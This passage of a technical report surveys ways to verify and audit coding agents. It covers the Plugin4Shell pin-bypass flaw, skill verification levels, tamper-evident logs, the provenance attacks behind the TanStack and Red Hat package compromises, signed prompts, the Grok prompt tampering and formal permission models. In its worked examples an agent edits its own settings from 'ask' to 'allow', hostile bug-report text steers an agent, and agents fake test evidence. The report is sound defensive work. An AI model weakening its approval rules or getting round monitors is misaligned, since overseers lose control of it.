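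Someone has to keep updating the pins, because pinning a plugin to an old commit also blocks security fixes. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that Anthropic's official plugin repository for Claude Code updates its pinned hashes nightly. A pin protects users from a swapped plugin between updates, but at each update they depend on whatever review the new commit gets.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

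In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw that made such pins unreliable in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they had received it.

A Git branch is a movable label for a line of development, and some hosting services allow its name to look exactly like a commit hash. When a name could mean either, Git prefers the branch, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned hash, fill it with different code and make it the default. The agent would install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the pinned commit cleanly.

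Gemini CLI had a variant of the problem. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it by a standard label that an attacker could also use as a branch name.

AIR calls this a zero-click attack because the victim only needs to have installed a reviewed and correctly pinned plugin, and the agent then pulls in the swapped code by itself. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, through a stolen account, a change of owner or a maintainer who turns malicious. AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents is the number that were vulnerable, not the number attacked.

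AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified this on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
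| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved consumer users to another tool in June |

GitHub's reference page for Copilot's command-line tool described pinned plugins as immune to branch changes, although AIR knew of no fix for Copilot. As of 18 September, the flaw had no number in the public vulnerability list, and no vendor had published an advisory. A company that tracks known flaws by number would have missed it, as would a Claude Code user who relies on the release notes to decide whether to update.

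Marketplaces could do little about the problem. They could restrict plugins to hosting services that forbid branch names shaped like hashes, but AIR believes GitHub is almost the only one. This would exclude other services that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't help with the Gemini CLI variant. The fix has to be in the agent. Constantin describes it as a single line that checks which commit is present after the checkout and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

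### Verification levels for skills

A working pin ensures that the agent gets the files somebody chose, but neither a pin nor a signature establishes that those files are safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) therefore proposes treating a skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it. Under this proposal, how thoroughly the skill was verified determines which of the agent's actions need a person's approval.

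A skill in this scheme consists of a manifest, the content (instructions and scripts), and a signature over both. The manifest lists the skill's signer, version, secrecy label, verification level, and every capability the skill may use, such as reading files under a certain path, contacting a certain host, or making a payment.

Metere separates actions that the runtime (the program that runs the agent) can undo by itself from those it can't. It holds a reversible file change in a buffer, and then commits it or rolls it back. Sending an email and transferring money are irreversible. The level matters for irreversible actions:

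| Level | What someone has done | Irreversible actions the manifest declares | Irreversible actions it doesn't declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person approves each one | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Go ahead without a prompt | May go to a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | Go ahead without a prompt; the session stops if actions and log disagree | May go to a person |
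| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for tested | As for tested |

Metere justifies the scheme by arguing that a busy operator who has to approve every irreversible action will soon approve all of them unread. Fewer approval requests might leave operators enough attention to read the ones that remain. Nobody has reached the formal level yet, and Metere calls it aspirational.

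The largest step in the table is the early one to the declared level, where a skill can make payments without a prompt if payments are on its list. Metere insists that a runtime shouldn't infer trust from a signature, but the only evidence at this level is one trusted person's signed statement that they looked at the skill. Testing adds checks but doesn't remove any more prompts.

Metere also gives two different rules for actions that a manifest doesn't declare. In one passage, the runtime denies them. In the description of the gate, they go through the normal approval process, as in the table. Denial is stricter and simpler to audit, but it would stop a skill whose author forgot to declare an action.

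To pass as tested, a skill must meet what Metere calls a biconditional criterion. Every observable side effect must match an approved and executed entry in the log, and every such entry must match a side effect. This would expose a skill that takes unlogged actions, but not one that emails a confidential file to the wrong person with its manifest's approval, because the email would match its log entry.

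The split between reversible and irreversible actions doesn't suit the invented company's settings file. Changing `ask` to `allow` is a file write that the runtime could undo, so a skill with permission to write in the project folder could make the change without a person seeing it. The harm comes at 02:00, when another session reads the file. The settings file would need the rule that Metere applies to loaded skills. Metere treats an edit to a loaded skill as irreversible, so the agent needs approval for it, and the edited skill must be verified again before the next session.

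That rule is valuable for agents that write their own skills. Metere treats a self-written skill as a possible attack even if the agent isn't malicious, because the runtime can't distinguish a mistake from the result of hostile text. The runtime never adds a new skill to a running session or raises a skill's level while the agent is running.

Metere took the scheme from a working program made by Metere's company, Enclawed, but only sketches how to evaluate the scheme. As with ETDI, the paper argues for the rules but doesn't establish how well they work in practice.

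### What the standards ask for

The common standards require much less than these papers recommend. GitHub published the newest, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026 together with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). It defines a plugin as a folder with a manifest, optional skills and an optional list of tool servers, so developers can package a plugin once for many agents.

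According to the project's website, Agent Plugins, the standard leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each client. The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents* also lists sandboxing and trust as outside the standard, and *A Common Standard for AI Agents* describes it as a packaging format without security requirements. This narrow scope probably made it easier for competitors with very different permission systems to agree. It also allows the same plugin to run in one product that checks its digest at every start and in another that never checks it.

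Skills have their own specification, which Anthropic handed to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that the specification had no version number until then. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidelines. The numbers would apply only to the specification, so a user couldn't use them to identify which version of a particular skill an agent has loaded.

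A release candidate of the Model Context Protocol dated 28 July 2026 drops the mandatory handshake and session identifiers, according to the AAIF, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. This helps providers handle more traffic. But checking a server at the start of a conversation would then give a client less assurance about later calls, because a copy running different code might answer them.

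### When a signature helps

The failures above suggest a rule for loading a component. Let *B*ₜ be everything that affects the component's behaviour, as it stands at the moment of loading, *t*. Let *D* be the digest and *v* the version number that the approver signed together, with signature σ. The harness should load the component only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(D, v, \sigma) = 1, \qquad H(B_t) = D, \qquad v \ge v_{\min}$$

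where *pk* is the approver's public key and *v*ₘᵢₙ is the oldest version still acceptable.

Most of the difficulty is in *B*ₜ. For a skill, it includes the scripts and reference files as well as the main instructions. For an entry like Cursor's, it includes the program that the command starts. If a plugin lists a remote tool server, a digest of the plugin covers the server's address but not its code. Zhou's certificates widen *B*ₜ to an agent's whole tool configuration, but they don't cover the remote server's code either.

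The subscript *t* also matters. The agents in Plugin4Shell never compared what they had installed with the pin. The one-line fix adds that comparison at installation, but the agent may be able to edit the files on disk afterwards. A harness that repeated the comparison at every start would detect such an edit. This would probably be fast enough to be practical, given how fast Zhou's similar check was.

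*pk*, *v*ₘᵢₙ and the record of past approvals must be out of the agent's reach, like the approver's private key. In ETDI, the provider holds the signing key, so the user's agent can't use it. But the client stores the approvals, and an agent that can write to this store can add its own approval. Bhatt and colleagues assume that the user and host application are trustworthy. Metere locks the list of trusted keys before the agent reads any outside text, but assumes that nobody has tampered with the runtime program. Neither assumption is safe when the agent can edit its own harness, unless these parts are under a separate account, as in the setup Chen and colleagues use.

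Without *v*ₘᵢₙ, anyone who can replace files can restore an old version whose signature is still valid. Metere's runtime rejects an older manifest if it has already seen a newer one. But a new laptop, or a cloud agent that starts each job in a fresh environment, has no record of a newer manifest and would accept the old one. Both need either *v*ₘᵢₙ from a protected source outside the machine or signatures that expire. If the latest version is broken, the owner can go back to an older one by signing its files again under a new, higher number. This records the decision and keeps the check in place.

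## Tamper-evident records of changes to prompts and agent code

A signature covers one version of a file, but an investigator often needs to know how the file reached that version and who approved each step. This requires a record of changes that the agent cannot alter unnoticed. The usual way to build one is to link log entries into a hash chain.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the invented company logs each change to `settings.json`. An entry *e*ᵢ holds the time, the digest *d*ᵢ of the new content, the author, the approval, and the previous entry's digest:

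$$e_i = (t_i, d_i, \text{author}_i, \text{approval}_i, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_i = H(e_i)$$

By Wednesday morning, when the developer has noticed the damage and restored the old setting, the log has three entries:

| Entry | Time | New content | Author | Approval | Previous digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:00 | D1 (`ask`) | Developer | Lead engineer | None |
| 2 | Tuesday 15:00 | D2 (`allow`) | Agent's account | None | *h*₁ |
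| 3 | Wednesday 09:00 | D1 (`ask`) | Developer | Lead engineer | *h*₂ |

If someone later replaces "None" in entry 2 with "Lead engineer" to make the change to `allow` look approved, the digest of entry 2 becomes *h*₂′, but entry 3 still contains *h*₂. Anyone who recomputes the digests will find the mismatch, but they won't learn the original text of entry 2 unless they have another copy.

The approval should be a signature, because the agent could have typed the engineer's name at 15:00 and the chain would have preserved the forged approval. The engineer should sign *h*₁ along with D2. Including *h*₁ ties the approval to one point in the history, so the agent can't reuse an approval that the engineer gave for an isolated test machine.

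Many teams already have a chain of this sort in Git, because each commit includes the hash of its parent. But a commit's author field is free text, which the Miasma attacker exploited.

### What a bare chain misses

Someone who can write to the whole log can repair the mismatch by putting *h*₂′ into entry 3. This also changes the digest of entry 3, but no later entry refers to it, so the rewritten log passes every check. A longer log is hardly any safer, because a computer can recalculate thousands of digests in a moment.

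Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the attacker deletes entries 2 and 3, the remaining entry is a valid chain, identical to the log on Monday.

The log's operator can also keep two versions of the log, and show the developers the original and the auditor one in which the engineer approved entry 2. Security researchers call this a split view. Each version is internally consistent, so neither the auditor nor the developers can detect the deception alone.

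### Outside signatures, saved digests and public logs

A signing service that the agent doesn't control can sign the latest digest after each entry. An attacker who rewrites the log then needs a new signature. The service must reject any log that doesn't extend the last one it signed, or the attacker can get the rewritten version signed. Even with this check, Monday's signature on *h*₁ remains valid, so a reader who sees only entry 1 can't tell that two entries are missing.

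The company can detect the cut by saving the latest digest and the number of entries on a separate machine. This protects the log up to the last save. If the save runs at midnight, someone could remove the 15:00 entry at 20:00 without leaving a mismatch, so a small company would do better to save the digest after every change.

Split views are harder, because the operator itself may be dishonest. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, have auditors challenge such an operator to prove that recorded events are still present and that today's log is consistent with the log as they saw it earlier. With a simple chain, an auditor would have to go through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the digests in a tree instead. For four entries, the root of such a tree is

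$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where ‖ joins two values. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₁ and *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄). The auditor computes *h*₂ from the entry itself, combines the three values and compares the result with *r*.

A transparency log uses a tree like this to keep a record that anyone can inspect. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains that the proof that a record is in a log of *N* records grows only with the logarithm of *N*. For a million records, the proof takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that the log still contains any earlier state a client remembers. Crosby and Wallach's program handled more than 1,750 events a second, far more than changes to a company's agent settings would generate.

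Even if the log is published, the operator could still give readers a split view by sending them different roots. To guard against this, readers have to compare roots or rely on outside witnesses who sign a root only if it extends the last one they signed. If each reader requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting roots, so a split view would require every shared witness to be dishonest. With four signatures required out of five, the operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses.

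The company only needs to publish the digests, not the settings. But an outsider could hash both likely versions of a short file and see which one matches, so the company should hash each entry together with a random value that it keeps secret.

These methods apply only to the log's history. As Crosby and Wallach point out in their slides, the methods can't keep anyone from logging junk.

### Build provenance for code an agent wrote

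Software distributors use the same techniques to record how they built a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for what the record must contain and how well the build system must protect it. The in-toto project provides a format in which each statement identifies an item by its digest and makes a particular type of claim about it. Sigstore lets developers sign these statements without having to guard a permanent key. It checks a short-lived token that identifies the build job, issues a short-lived certificate, and enters the signature in a public transparency log.

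Together they can show which service built a package, from which repository and with which parameters. If an agent wrote the source code, this record begins too late, because the build service handles the agent's commit like any other. The in-toto format allows new types of claim, so a team could add one for authorship:

| Field | What to record | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name and exact version | Changes the provider makes behind the same name |
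| Prompt | Digests of the system prompt, instruction files, memory and request | Web pages and files the agent read while working |
| Tools | Digests of the tool definitions, and a log of calls | The code of remote servers |
| Human approver | A signature over the digest of the exact change | Whether the person read it |

The harness would have to write this record outside the agent's control, since an agent could fill it in incorrectly. SLSA 1.2 already covers part of the last row. Its Source Track records whether a repository enforced its branch protection and review rules for a commit, and which identities took part.

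An independent party can check a build record by rebuilding the package from the same source and comparing the result with the original, provided the build always gives the same output. A model given the same prompt will usually write different code, so nobody can check an authorship record by running the agent again.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, eight days before the npm attack described earlier, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm got into the build pipeline of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. The attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages, all with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how they did this.

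The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the original repository's permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache, and the release workflow later loaded them. The malicious code then ran inside the release job, took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. Sigstore accepted the token because it was genuine. The attestations listed the right builder, repository and workflow, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

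Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, but the SLSA project disputes this. The provenance built into npm reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache and no build can reach the signing secrets. The project argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache attack. That follows from the requirements, though the project has an interest in blaming the platform rather than its own standard. It also concedes that the misconfigured workflow was outside the standard's scope, and that GitHub's current route to Level 3 shifts trust to whoever controls a shared workflow.

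The SLSA project believes that a much simpler check, monitoring for packages published by failed runs, would have detected the attack within minutes. Both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure".

Isolation would probably not have helped in a second case, on 1 June 2026. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to push malicious commits that bypassed code review. The pipeline built them as instructed and published at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The provenance was again valid and accurate. A customer who also required evidence of review, such as Source Track records, could have rejected the packages.

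The Red Hat attack is the better comparison for an agent that edits its own harness. The agent doesn't need to steal a token or poison a cache, because it already has permission to commit, and the pipeline will build what it commits.

### Authenticated prompts and contexts

A record of files doesn't cover the instructions and results that accumulate while an agent runs. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing these too. When an agent breaks a user's request into smaller steps, it creates a new prompt for each one. In the proposal, a prompt is a signed object

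$$P = (\text{text}, \text{id}, \text{parent}, \text{policy}, \sigma)$$

where σ is the agent's signature over the other fields. Each derived prompt also carries the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the user's original request. Its policy can only be as permissive as the parent's or stricter. Before a tool runs, an enforcement point outside the model checks the signature and the policy.

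The other half of the proposal protects the context, by which Rajagopalan and Rao mean the conversation history, intermediate results and other state the agent builds up. They protect it in three ways:

- Principal binding assigns every context to one user or agent, and the system rejects updates from anyone else. One agent therefore can't write into another's history.
- A sequence number goes up after each operation. If the context is at 41, a request must carry the number 41. The context then moves to 42, and an attacker who resends the old request gets a rejection.
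- A hash chain links each state to the last one.

The chain uses the formula

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma_{\text{invocation}} \,\|\, \text{result})$$

where σ_invocation is the signature on the request that produced the result. If someone inserts a line such as "User has admin role" into the history without an authorised request, the recomputed digest no longer matches.

Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. They give one representative attack for each of six categories but don't state how many attacks they ran, so the 100% figure is little evidence of how the system would handle new ones. Detecting one of the six, a rephrased forbidden request, depends on an optional model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the original request. They class this model as advisory, unlike the signature and policy checks,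 which give a definite yes or no.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter scheme that wraps each user request and tool response in a tag containing a digest. The digest can depend on the input's origin, content and metadata. An application can record inputs with valid digests and reject the others before the model processes them.

A2AS doesn't specify how to compute the digest or who holds a key. Its examples show eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. If those are full digests and the computation uses no secret, an attacker could recompute the digest for altered text. Even if the digest were stored elsewhere, an attacker with an ordinary computer could find different text that matches it in about 4.3 billion attempts. Neelou and colleagues compare the scheme to signing web requests with a secret key, and a longer digest made with such a key would prevent both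 attacks.

### An authorised agent that writes harmful text

Both schemes would let the company's agent make a harmful change. Suppose the developer asks it to stop the nightly clean-up from failing, and the policy lets it write anywhere in the project folder. The agent derives a step that changes `ask` to `allow`, and signs it. The enforcement point finds a valid signature, an allowed file and the right sequence number. Principal binding allows this because the agent is updating its own context, and the hash chain gains a correct new link. Under A2AS, the developer's request also has a valid digest. The harmful word is on disk by 15:00, and its record passes every check.

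Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this limit, writing that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". A policy that denies writes to `settings.json` would stop the edit with or without a chain, but someone has to think of adding it. The drift score might not help, because the edit is a plausible way to do what the developer asked.

The outcome is similar if the idea came from a hostile bug report. The agent reads the report through an authorised tool call, so the text enters the hash chain as a legitimate result. The agent then turns the text into a new step and signs it with its own valid key. Rajagopalan and Rao list signature checks as the defence against injected instructions, but here only the policy can stop the attack. A2AS shows the same limit in an example where a tagged tool response, complete with digest, contains an email with a hostile instruction.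 The model ignores the instruction because of a separate written warning.

The records would help on Wednesday morning, though, because an investigator could use them to trace D2 back through the agent's steps to the developer's request and the bug report.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

People also change prompts without permission, and reviewing and publishing prompts can help address this. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

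VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review.

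A similar change had briefly made Grok censor some of its sources in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote at the time that an employee had pushed the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. Coding agents can be overeager in much the same way, and compulsory review would address both problems.

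Publishing Grok's prompts partly worked. In July 2025, after Grok said its surname was Hitler, Willison (2025) could quote the commit in which xAI told the model to avoid searching the web for its own identity. Outsiders could also see that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

But the published history didn't always match the prompt in use. Earlier that month Grok had posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed prompt text that encouraged it not to fear offending people. Willison found that this text appeared nowhere in the published history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the incident to an update in upstream code and removed the code responsible.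 If code outside the published files added the text, even a perfect Git history of those files would not have recorded it.

To close this gap, xAI's servers would have to log the digest of the complete prompt just before sending the prompt to the model, and xAI would have to publish that log. Readers would still have to trust xAI to log honestly, since they can't see the servers. xAI did publish more than some of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no system prompt transparency for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

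### Marks inside the harness or the work trace

An external record is of little use if someone copies the harness without it. Some researchers therefore mark the harness itself with a hidden pattern that someone with the secret key can recognise later.

*What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such marks survive when a plagiarist puts a leaked harness through an automatic improvement loop. The model that rewrites the harness is not told about the mark.

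Published marks did badly. One that uses a statistical pattern in the prompt's wording disappeared from all 12 copies because the loop rewrote the whole prompt. AgentMark, which hides a code in the agent's choices, survived in 5 of 12 copies. Many of its failures were caused by its two-file layout, and when it was put in a single file, it survived in 9.

Li and colleagues then designed their own mark for an agent that plays text games about finding household objects. The harness contains a table of likely places for each of 61 kinds of object. Where several places are about equally likely, a secret key determines their order. The owner watches where a suspected copy searches first and compares this with the orders that 199 other keys would give. The table raises the agent's success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%, so a plagiarist who deletes it would lower the copy's success rate.

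They detected this mark in 62 of 76 copies, but the result depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting:

| Improvement loop | Rewriting model | Copies with the mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama 3.3 | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

The failures with gpt-oss happened because the model copied a few rows and wrote a comment that the rest was unchanged, and the loop saved this as the new file. Detection fell from 34 of 36 copies after one accepted rewrite to 28 of 40 after two or more, though gpt-oss accounts for five of the twelve misses in the second group.

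A plagiarist who knows the scheme can remove the mark by shuffling the equally likely places, with no measurable downside. Even one who doesn't know the scheme can remove the mark by accident. When Li and colleagues asked models to make code more general or remove hard-coded data, 75 to 100% of Qwen3.6's rewrites and all of gpt-6-luna's lost the mark.

Unlike a change log, such a mark is meant to support a claim that one harness descends from another. It has to survive edits to do that, so it doesn't help detect a change such as `ask` to `allow`, which would leave it intact.

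Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TrajMark*, address that conflict by putting two kinds of mark in a coding agent's work trace, the visible list of its searches, file reads, edits and tests. A robust mark identifies the owner through the choice between similar ways of reading a file. Fragile marks, called seals, reveal alterations. A seal is an extra read-only action that the harness inserts after a stretch of work *S*ₖ. It comes in twelve types, and the secret key *K* determines which one:

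$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(k \,\|\, \sigma_{k-1} \,\|\, S_k) \bmod 12$$

An HMAC is a digest that only someone with the key can compute. This scheme is a hash chain with very short digests. Each digest is a choice among twelve types, which carries about 3.6 bits, compared with 256 for SHA-256. An altered stretch therefore has roughly a 1 in 12 chance of matching its seal by luck. Adding a seal over each pair reduces the chance that it matches both seals to about 1 in 144.

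In tests with three agents and three models, Zeng and colleagues detected 95.5 to 100% of single edits to the trace. When they altered one randomly chosen action, they could place 95.8% of the changes within a protected region. The agents solved 26.9% of tasks with the marks and 26.3% without, so the extra actions didn't noticeably hurt performance.

Anyone who holds the key can forge the marks, and an old trace remains valid if someone presents it as new. Zeng and colleagues recommend an ordinary cryptographic log wherever a trusted logger exists, and intend the marks for traces released without one. The seals also cover only part of each action. For an edit, they cover its type, position and file name, but not the text written, so someone could change `allow` back to `ask` in the released trace of Tuesday's session and every seal would still match.

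## Formal models that tie permissions to an approved version

The invented company can use a change log to trace the word `allow` on Wednesday morning, but by then the nightly job has already used it. Three models published in 2026 are meant to act sooner, by making an agent's access depend on whether it is still the agent that someone approved. The narrowest covers one agent's tools when the agent requests access. A broader one covers an agent that keeps changing while it holds permissions, and the broadest covers all versions descended from one approved agent.

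Each model comes with proofs that its results hold whenever its assumptions do, so the proofs' practical value depends on whether a company can make those assumptions true.

### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

Zhou puts an agent's tools into its certificate and leaves the conversation out. A language model receives both as one stream of text, but they are very different for the software around the model. The tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while the conversation influences which actions the agent chooses and changes constantly.

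The certificate contains a digest of the agent's manifest, the list of its tools:

$$H = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\mathrm{canonical}(\{(\text{id}_i, \text{version}_i, h_i, P_i)\})\big)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the digest of a tool's code and *P*ᵢ is the tool's permissions. "Canonical" means the list has a fixed order and format, so the same tools always give the same digest.

When an agent asks for a credential, such as the password to the production database, a verifier makes four checks and refuses at the first failure:

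1. The certificate must lead back to a trusted issuer through a chain of valid signatures. An agent may certify sub-agents, but it can't give them more rights than it has, and each step down must reduce the number of further steps allowed.
2. The digest of the agent's current tools must match the certified digest.
3. The agent's certified trust level must be high enough for this credential.
4. The issuer must not have revoked the certificate.

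The timing is useful to the company because the verifier compares the digests at 02:00, when the nightly job requests production access. It doesn't matter that the change happened eleven hours earlier in a harmless setting. But the verifier would detect `allow` only if the manifest lists the approval requirement among the shell's permissions. If the manifest just lists a shell, the digest stays the same and the job gets its password.

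Changes to memories and preferences also leave *H* the same, since Zhou excludes them. For closed-source tools, *h*ᵢ is only the digest of the public description (name, version and interface), so a provider can replace the code without changing *h*ᵢ, as in the Daily Wallpaper example. Zhou also concedes that certifying a shell does little to establish what the agent will do with it.

Zhou proves that an agent loses access if its tool list changes. The proof assumes that the hash function is sound and that the verifier sees the true current list. In a variant that keeps the tool list private, the agent computes the digest itself, so a compromised agent could keep computing it from the old list.

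### Replaying the model's answers

Zhou proposes replaying the agent's work to catch some of these hidden changes. A verifier reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the new output with the old, for example by counting the positions where both texts have the same character. Whoever sent the input also signs its digest, so a compromised agent can't invent an input that would explain its output.

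Suppose an attacker has swapped the model for one that gives clearly different answers to a share *p* of prompts. The substitute passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small error probability α gives an upper limit on *p* for a model that has passed every test:

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the limit is about 3%, so after 100 passes the verifier can be 95% confident that the answers differ on at most 3% of prompts. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 prompts. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day could still give 30 wrong answers a day within the 3% limit.

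The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what the agent will later encounter. A substitute that misbehaves only when its input names the production database would pass any number of tests that mention only the test database. In Zhou's experiment, which trained three kinds of hidden trigger into three open models, replay detected the altered models at a rate of at least 90% in every configuration. It could detect them because the training had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could avoid changing those answers.

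A more practical difficulty is that the honest model must reproduce its own answers. If it fails 1% of replays by chance, it will pass 100 in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Zhou measured how well nine models reproduced their own answers with random sampling turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself on 98.7% of characters on average and Kimi K2.5 on 16.9%. At the best threshold Zhou found for this measure, the share of honest answers flagged and the share of substitutes accepted added up to about 43%.

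*DiFR* (2025), which Zhou builds on, describes a much more sensitive test for open models. If the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, the provider has almost no freedom in what it can output. The test could detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly from 300 output tokens (word fragments). For a closed model, the verifier needs the provider to keep the same version available.

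Replay also can't show whether a model's input or edit was sound. If one agent in a chain can't be replayed, the agents after it may have processed bad input correctly, and replaying them won't reveal the problem. If the declared model did write `allow` at 15:00, a perfect replay will produce `allow` again and the test will pass. This can show which model did the work, but a person still has to judge the edit.

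### Which changes make an old approval stale

A certificate tied to a tool list assumes that the list captures what matters about the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that it often doesn't. They list six kinds of change that can make an earlier grant of permissions out of date:

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
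| Control state | A new model, prompt, skill or saved memory | Something different now chooses the agent's actions |
| Capability | A new tool or credential | The agent may have effects it couldn't have before |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | A program the user never evaluated uses the grant |
| Task phase | The agent moves from editing code to pushing it | The next actions are harder to undo |
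| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a standing instruction | An outsider may now steer the agent |
| Enforcement | A weaker approval rule, sandbox or log | The safeguard that justified the grant is gone |

The company's change from `ask` to `allow` belongs in the last row. For such changes, Zhang and Zhang recommend refusing by default and requiring an update path that the agent doesn't control.

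Equal manifests are therefore not enough for continued trust. An unchanged tool may call a different program on a remote server. An agent may also finish its tests and start pushing code to a shared branch, which has much greater consequences even though neither the agent nor its manifest has changed.

A grant can also remain safe after the manifest changes. A tool update changes the digest, but it may not let the agent do anything new if a tightly controlled environment limits the tool. Withdrawing the grant would then interrupt useful work without making anyone safer.

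### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user fixes three things when issuing a grant. The ceiling *B* is the set of all effects the agent may have under the grant. The initial permissions *P*₀ are a subset of *B*. The "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change that leave the grant in force, and any other change suspends it before the next protected action.

The agent's permissions can move below the ceiling. They may shrink freely, and they may grow if the agent meets a stated condition, such as passing performance tests. In both cases a monitor outside the agent applies

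$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

where the superscript marks the proposed permissions. Suppose the ceiling allows editing files, running tests and pushing to a branch. If the agent has done well and the system proposes all of these plus deployment to production, the intersection removes deployment. Only a new grant from the user can add it.

The main theorem states that changes to the agent can't give it effects above the ceiling. Let Eff be the effects an action really has and Req the effects the monitor thinks it is approving. Then, for every action the monitor admits,

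$$\mathrm{Eff} \subseteq \mathrm{Req} \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

This short chain holds only if every protected effect passes through the monitor and the monitor's description of an action covers everything the action will do. Sub-agents must also get no more permissions than their parent has, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor.

The ceiling *B* doesn't depend on the evidence, so a company can let weak evidence decide how much of *B* an agent gets. An agent that fakes its test results can at most reach *B*, which the user has already accepted as the worst case. Some schemes give agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang conclude that if an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, such a scheme guarantees only that the agent stays within the highest level of autonomy, whatever its current level. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent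 can't produce, such as a fresh signature from a person.

They also construct a case where the theorem fails because the monitor is out of date. A harness reloads its configuration and gains a network tool, but the monitor is not updated. The agent then asks to run the local tests, which is permitted, with a configuration that sends the output to the new server. The monitor correctly applies its rule to outdated information about the agent, and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this without limit. The case is realistic because Claude Code's harness applies most settings changes as soon as a file changes.

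The date of the grant can cause a similar failure because the envelope covers only changes made since the user issued the grant. If the company's scheduler issues a new grant at 02:00 every night, the 15:00 edit comes before the next grant, and the model treats `allow` as part of the agent that the company accepted. To prevent this, the grant would have to date from the last reviewed version, or the scheduler would have to compare the file with D1 before issuing a new grant.

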